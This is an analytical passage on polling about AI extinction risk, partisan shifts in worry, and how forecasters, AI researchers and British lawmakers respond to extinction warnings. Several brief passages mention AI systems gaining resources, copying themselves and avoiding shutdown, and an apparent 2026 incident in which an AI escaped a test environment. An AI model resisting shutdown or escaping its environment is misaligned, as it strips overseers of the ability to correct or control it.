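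A few days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In October, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

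The figures of 46% in April 2023, 63% in mid-September 2026 and 73% two weeks later each come from a different question, so comparing them can't establish that worry surged. Politico's total includes people who see a "moderate" risk, many of whom might have told YouGov that they were not very concerned.

The September polls show that worry was widespread however pollsters asked about it. They came during an unusual few weeks when Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had called for slower development and President Trump had dismissed the warnings. In the Politico poll, about half of participants thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

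### Worry did not make AI a priority

Far more voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction than considered it a top issue. In a May and June 2026 poll of 3,008 voters by The Argument, a political magazine, about a quarter thought extinction was likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Even if everyone in that 6% expected extinction, at least three quarters of the voters who expected it did not name AI.

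This need not be irrational. Many people probably don't plan around the belief, as the 2023 polls on daily worry suggested. A voter may also think that AI is likely to end humanity one day but that no politician on the ballot can do much about it.

Whether AI has become more salient depends on how pollsters measure it. When Blue Rose Research asked Americans to rate 39 issues, AI came 29th but had climbed faster than any other. An issue can move up a list without becoming many people's top concern, though, and the share who name AI as their most important issue unprompted has stayed close to zero. Fewer than 1% named it in 2023, and fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers before the 2026 midterms. The questions were worded differently, so the two figures can't show a fall, but both are so low that any rise must have been small.

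In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, so the poll can't show which they would prioritize.

In a discussion of The Argument's poll, participants suggested that it might take a crisis to make AI a more salient issue. They compared AI to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The comparison is a reasonable warning against assuming that AI's salience will stay low, but it doesn't show what sort of event would raise it.

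### Liberals moved and conservatives stayed put

The more striking change is between political groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about extinction from AI in 2023. In September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Subtracting conservatives from liberals gives

42 − 45 = −3 points in 2023, and 61 − 44 = +17 points in 2026

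so the gap moved by 20 points. Liberals account for 19 of them and conservatives for one. Because conservatives started out slightly more worried, the first few points of liberal movement closed the old gap, and the distance between the groups grew by 14 points, from 3 to 17.

This is lopsided polarization. Conservatives were about as worried as before, so nothing in these figures suggests that they recoiled from the idea of extinction.

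Chance is an unlikely explanation. If each poll included about 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be at most

1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / 300) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points, a little more after weighting. A subtler problem is that the polls did not follow the same individuals. People who called themselves liberal in 2026 may not have done so in 2023, and a few who changed their label could have brought their views on AI with them. That could account for some of the 19 points but hardly for most of them.

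The timing of the split is less clear. In YouGov's poll of March and April 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about extinction. With about 360 Democrats and 310 Republicans in the sample, the four-point gap could easily be due to chance. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking's smaller survey of 16 worries found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI.

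By September 2026, the parties differed on several questions. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That suggests the split over extinction opened mainly during the summer. But ideology and party differ, and committed liberals may have diverged earlier without shifting the average Democrat much. YouGov could settle this by breaking down its 2024, 2025 and early 2026 polls by ideology.

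A YouGov question from August 2025 seems to contradict this. Asked to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. Much of the difference arises because 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer picks for AI. A question that limits the number of answers can make a group look less worried about AI when it is just more worried about something else.

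### Was it convergence or polarization?

A 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll found Trump voters more worried about AI than Biden voters. Pew's surveys also found a partisan gap, but it later closed. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats in 2021 and 2023 to say that AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, but by 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*.

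The convergence between the parties that Pew found may have been temporary. If one party starts out less worried than the other and its worry keeps rising faster than the other's, it will draw level and then become the more worried party. That would explain why Pew found convergence and YouGov later found a split, though the two organisations asked about different things, and the parties may still stay level on Pew's question.

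Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) repeats two questions about trust. The table lists them with the other repeated questions that have figures for both sides. A positive number in the gap columns means the left was more worried or distrustful.

| Question and dates | Gap before | Gap after | Movement | Change on the left | Change on the right |
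|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov, 2023 to September 2026) | −3 | +17 | 20 | +19 | −1 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, 2023 to 2025) | about −15 | +1 | about 16 | – | – |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew, 2024 to 2026) | −16 | +13 | 29 | +20 | −9 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly (Pew, 2024 to 2026) | −1 | +12 | 13 | +6 | −7 |

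On every question, the left became more worried relative to the right. The largest shift was in confidence in the government. An obvious explanation is that a Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys, and people generally trust a government more when their own side runs it.

The question about companies is a purer case of polarization, because the two sides moved in opposite directions. The national total does not show this, since it was 59% in both years.

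Axios (2026) found a similar split over particular companies in its annual reputation survey with the Harris Poll. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. For Anthropic the gap was only one point. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, which may have kept it from gaining as much Republican goodwill as other AI companies. The heads of both companies had signed the CAIS statement in 2023, so signing it probably does not explain the wider partisan gap for OpenAI.

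Demand for regulation still crosses party lines, but less evenly than some coverage implies. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, in which two thirds thought the government had done too little about AI. The article begins by saying that Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed "in roughly equal measure", but it later reports a 24-point gap between Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%).

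The gap probably exaggerates how much the parties disagree about rules for AI. In 2026, a Democrat could say the government had done too little because of the state of AI regulation or because Trump was president. Participants in the same survey also judged whether Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. The partisan gap on AI was 65 points, which is very large but was the smallest for any issue. About a quarter of participants thought the two would have done much the same on AI, compared with 7% on immigration.

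Ortutay and Sanders report that in autumn 2026, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few gave either party an advantage on the issue. Many people evidently disapproved of the president's approach without concluding that his opponents would do better.

### What timing can and cannot show

At least five things could explain these trends: the warnings of 2023, better AI, the change of president in January 2025, visible incidents such as the Hugging Face hack, and the new warnings of September 2026. Timing is most useful for ruling out explanations, because a cause can't come after its effect.

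The 2023 warnings could explain the jump in British concern that year. They are a poor explanation for the American trend, since concern there fell for a year and a half afterward. They explain the split between liberals and conservatives least well, because conservatives were slightly more worried in 2023 and liberals did not become the more worried group until at least two years later. The warnings may still have had a delayed effect by leading people who heard them in 2023 to take the incidents of 2026 more seriously, and no poll can rule this out.

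Steady improvement in AI could explain a gradual rise in concern, such as the one in the Observatory's surveys. But AI also improved in 2024, when Americans' concern about extinction was falling, and the improvement should have been as visible to conservatives as to liberals. The Observatory suggests that the latest increase came from faster progress combined with the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, its name for that season's incidents and the heavy coverage of them. It offers this as a personal impression, and its last two surveys are too far apart to test it.

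The September warnings could have affected only the polls taken after them, and Politico had no matching August poll to compare with. The warnings can't explain the recovery in concern between late 2024 and spring 2026, because it came before them.

The change of president best explains why worry rose among liberals but not conservatives. In the experiments that Coppock reviewed, arguments moved the left and the right in the same direction and by similar amounts, so if AI incidents or warnings alone had driven the trend, conservatives should have become more worried too. Group cues, by contrast, divide people in this way. Trump promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed talk of extinction, and Axios suggests that his enthusiasm reassured some Republicans.

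Up to late 2024, right-leaning outlets gave existential risk a slightly larger share of their coverage of AI's harms than left-leaning outlets did, so the one-sided trend may not be due to liberals hearing more about the danger. The messengers may matter more than the amount of coverage. Warnings from the three men who called for a slowdown in September had already failed to convince conservatives in focus groups run by Engagious.

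Even if party cues did contribute, the polls can't show how much. Suppose that incidents and better AI raised concern equally on both sides, and that party cues then pushed liberals up and conservatives down by equal amounts. The changes of +19 and −1 would give

shared + cue = 19 and shared − cue = −1, so shared = 9 and cue = 10

On that reading, events made everybody nine points more worried, and Trump's reassurance cancelled the effect among conservatives. But the cue need not have affected both sides equally. If it affected only liberals, events changed everyone's concern by about −1 point, effectively zero, and liberals became more worried because they distrusted the administration. Both explanations fit the same four percentages, but they have opposite implications for whether events can still persuade conservatives.

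Republican and Democratic cues should matter less in other countries, so opinion there offers a partial check on whether those cues explain rising worry in the United States. Britons were also growing more worried in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which suggests at least some shared cause. However, British attitudes to AI may still depend partly on attitudes to Trump.

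Better evidence would come from interviewing the same people repeatedly, or from a large poll already under way when an incident became public. Researchers could then compare people interviewed just before the news with similar people interviewed just after it, and see whether conservatives reacted before the president did. They could also test the effect of Trump's dismissal by randomly assigning people to see either the September warnings alone or the warnings followed by his dismissal.

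## How did officials, lawmakers and experts respond to extinction language?

Pollsters have asked the public about AI and extinction dozens of times, but hardly anyone has run an experiment on the people who make AI policy or advise on it. Most of the evidence about them comes from one small forecasting project, campaigners' accounts of their own meetings, and surveys without a control group.

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, tested how American state legislators reacted to different ways of framing AI, and found that stories persuaded them as much as expert information did. This is consistent with how Engagious' focus groups reacted to a real incident. But the stories were about AI's social, ethical and economic impacts, so the result is weak evidence of how legislators would react to a warning of extinction.

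### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

A survey of elected county, municipal and township officials in the United States polled 524 officials in April and May 2022, before the 2023 warnings, and 504 in May and June 2023, after them. Democrats supported regulating AI more consistently than Republicans did, but Republican support grew to a majority between the two waves. If the warnings had put Republican officials off regulation, their support should have fallen or grown less than it otherwise would have.

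The survey can't show that the warnings caused the increase. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter all came out between the waves, and an official who had seen what ChatGPT could do might have wanted rules for AI without thinking about extinction. The CAIS statement is an even less likely cause, because it came out on 30 May, when the second wave was already under way. Comparing officials who answered before that date with those who answered after would be a better test.

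### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

Extinction warnings may fail to persuade informed people because those people have never heard the full argument. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the institute paired 11 people sceptical of the danger with 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

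The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Participants read background material, debated on an online forum and, every two weeks, held a video call with a member of the other group, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so severe that the world's population or economy would stay tiny for a very long time.

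| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates barely changed. Their median rose by one chance in 5,000, while their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

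The concerned group's shift was only partly due to the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because policymakers and the public were starting to respond to the danger. One, who went from 60% to 30%, partly credited a change in public awareness that had culminated in "a public statement by most of the leading figures", almost certainly the CAIS statement, which came out the day before the project ended. So an extinction warning can make someone who already believes it *less* pessimistic, by showing that others are taking the problem seriously. In a poll that measured only the estimated chance of extinction, that would look like a failure to persuade.

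Misunderstanding also doesn't explain very well why the sceptics' views didn't shift. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side would have written. The sceptics understood the argument researchers call instrumental convergence, that many different goals would give an AI a reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down, but they put little trust in predictions that depended on several theoretical steps. They also thought that even an AI that killed many people would find it very hard to kill everyone.

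There is a mathematical reason to expect small movements from people who start this low. A consistent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. If a sceptic at 0.1% thinks there is a probability p that new evidence will take them to 1% or higher, then

p × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so p ≤ 10%

A sceptic who expected to be persuaded should already have had a higher estimate. The rule limits only how much people expect their estimates to change, so surprising evidence could still change them a lot.

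For the sceptics, such evidence would be a demonstration of real-world danger. One of the best test questions the two groups found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the disagreement between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face is closer to what the sceptics asked for than any argument is, though an AI that can escape a test environment may not be able to survive outside it.

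Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a change of mind among trusted peers would mean those peers had learned something surprising. This gives some support to one aim of the Center for AI Safety's statement, which was to show worried experts how many others agreed with them.

The project is a poor guide to how most informed people would react. It had only 22 participants and no control group, and the institute chose the sceptics because they had put the chance of extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament. Participants in that tournament had an incentive to persuade one another, so any sceptics who were easy to persuade had probably changed their minds before the project began. The newcomers at the Harvard talk, by contrast, raised their estimates after an hour.

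Sceptics may not need to be persuaded that the probability is high. One sceptic told the group that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. The median sceptic put the chance of AI causing deaths on that scale by 2100 at 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure support for policies, so these remarks may not reflect the group's views.

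### What AI researchers know and accept

AI researchers as a whole are less sceptical than the superforecasters. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Most of them therefore did not find a warning of extinction outlandish, though the statement's signatories may have been more worried than the typical researcher.

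*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked at the beliefs behind such numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the average ratings are below.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
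|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

("Human-level AI" is shorthand here for what the survey called AGI, and defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.)

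Academics and industry researchers agreed, on average, that their colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe, but they also leaned towards thinking the risk overstated. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed with the first claim and 43% with the second, so at least

77 + 43 − 100 = 20%

agreed with both. These people might welcome research on catastrophic risks and still dislike a public statement that ranks AI with nuclear war. The third row also shows that the belief that people can just turn an AI off, which came up in Diffusion's British focus groups, is common among experts too.

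Many of the experts did not know the arguments well. 47% said they knew at least a fair amount about the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human interests, but only 21% said the same of instrumental convergence, the main reason for doubting that an off switch would work. Another 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.)

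Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about safety, so worry could have led to the knowledge. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship in the subject, and they would know these terms and worry about the risk whichever came first. There were very few of these researchers, and their averages are all consistent with a group of just seven people. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics also learned the arguments thoroughly without accepting the conclusion.

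Field also ran a small experiment, the only one here that tested warnings about advanced AI on experts. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four texts, which he assigned at random:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on how AI might pursue the wrong goals
- a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
- an older warning about other technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
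- a *Wired* article about AI misuse that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction, which served as the baseline

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and experts reacted to Aschenbrenner's scenario much as they did to the *Wired* article. Field thinks this may show how firmly experts hold their views. The experiment was too small to tell. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups was roughly

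1.96 × 1.2 × √(2 / 22) ≈ 0.7 points

on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after would reduce that somewhat, but a modest effect would still be easy to miss.

Experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, though again the differences could be due to chance. One complaint about the readings was that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", an objection the superforecasters had also made.

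### Briefing British parliamentarians

Since November 2024, the nonprofit ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, has systematically briefed British lawmakers about the risk of extinction from AI. Its campaign provides the best record of how politicians respond to the word "extinction", but nearly all of it comes from ControlAI or its allies.

García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the parliamentarians she met in the early months of ControlAI's campaign agreed to support a public statement. According to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 had signed by May 2026, and about 48.5% of those who did not support the campaign before a meeting went on to support it. Members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote this assessment. They declare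 the conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a number of MPs and staffers warned the campaign early on that nobody would put their name to a statement containing the word "extinction". These results show they were wrong, which is a reason to be cautious when political insiders say that a phrase will never work. The insiders may still have been right that the word costs some support, because nobody knows how many lawmakers would have signed a version without it.

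The text that lawmakers signed is also milder than it sounds, because they could sign it without believing in the extinction risk. Its first sentence accurately reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The second part praises specialised AI for boosting growth and says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. The third calls for binding regulation, which it describes as something the government had already promised. A lawmaker could sign mainly because of security concerns or to hold the government to its promise.

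García Martínez deliberately attributes the warning to others. If she says herself that AI poses an extinction risk, she expects the lawmaker to ask how, and a policy adviser from a campaign group has little authority to answer. So she hands over the list of people who signed the CAIS statement and lets the lawmaker read the names. Some lawmakers reply that company heads are exaggerating to attract investors, which much of the public also suspects. She then points to Hinton and Bengio, and to employees who gave up large sums to speak out. This approach is sensible, and it means the CAIS statement was still useful to campaigners two years later. But she reports no test comparing it with making the claim herself.

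Some lawmakers' reactions resemble those in the message tests. One parliamentarian stopped a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Fear appeal theory would predict this reaction, and García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier. Another lawmaker was confident that a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks. A staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. García Martínez noticed little difference between the parties, and found that a lawmaker's background or seniority mattered more.

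Lawmakers may also have followed one another. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50 the campaign found that supporters were introducing their colleagues. Some lawmakers may have signed because a respected colleague had, so the rising success rate doesn't mean that the argument had become more convincing. AI was also improving and causing more visible harm, as García Martínez acknowledges. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email.

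An experiment could isolate the effect of the word by offering a random half of lawmakers a statement without the sentence on extinction. If about half of them would sign either way, detecting a ten-point difference with 80% confidence of success would take

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 390 lawmakers

for each version, or 780 in all. The campaign had held just over 160 meetings by May 2026, so even this unusually large effort could have detected only a very large effect.

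### The words officials choose in public

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is the clearest case of a senior politician adopting the 2023 language. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* reports that she repeated the words of the CAIS statement in September 2023. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the harms of automated systems, sees this as a success for the industry's attempt to divert attention. Whatever the motive, her wording is better evidence of the statement's influence than a rise in a poll, because it can be traced to the statement.

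In Britain, ControlAI's list of supporters includes the former AI minister Viscount Camrose, the Labour MP John McDonnell and the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne. McDonnell and Swayne disagree about most other things. According to lgonza, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI when the campaign began.

Officials who dislike the word "extinction" are harder to identify. The MPs and staffers who warned ControlAI about it are anonymous, and a politician who finds a phrase off-putting can avoid it without explaining why. President Trump dismissed the warnings of September 2026, but he was rejecting the claim itself, so gentler wording might not have changed his response. It is also hard to tell why politicians stay silent. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), an analysis of opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers,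 found that academics, not politicians, led the debate about AI's risks. Swedish politicians may have been wary of the subject, or may just have had little to say about it yet.

Many officials who talk about catastrophe use frames other than extinction. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", in a speech that García Martínez quotes to lawmakers. Andy Burnham also used the loss-of-control frame in 2026, when he called for humans to keep control of AI. Ahmed (2026) reported in July that politicians in London increasingly thought AI should be formally recognized as a national and global security threat. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading that effort through ControlAI, which had also collected signatures using the word "extinction".

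ControlAI's statement combined extinction with security from the start, so these examples are not clear evidence of a retreat from extinction language. Politicians also often report the fear of extinction without endorsing it. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' page *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* collects officials' remarks for a campaign. One official quoted there says only that "there are people that say it takes over", while another refers directly to "potential doomsday scenarios". A politician's wording shows what they think is safe or useful to say, which may be more or less alarming than what they believe.

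### From signatures to law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, two years before von der Leyen spoke of extinction, so her warning can't be the reason the law exists. The warning could still have affected the final text, but her speech alone doesn't show that it did.

ControlAI's influence on British proposals is easier to trace. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment, which would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency and require ministers to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligent AI. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza's assessment came out in May.

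Sobel also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. Both proposals show that some lawmakers would do more than sign a statement, but not that any government had changed its policy.

The amendment defines an emergency as a likely large-scale disruption of infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. An MP could vote for it out of concern about cyberattacks. That may help it pass, but a vote in favour would be weak evidence that extinction warnings had persuaded anyone.

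ControlAI's campaign has had far less contact with the people who could adopt such a policy. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. Backbench pressure can still matter eventually. Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a climate law in 2005 and collected the signatures of 412 MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But by then most politicians already accepted that climate change was real, and around 200,000 people were writing to their MPs as part of the campaign. About 46 of the 650 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026.
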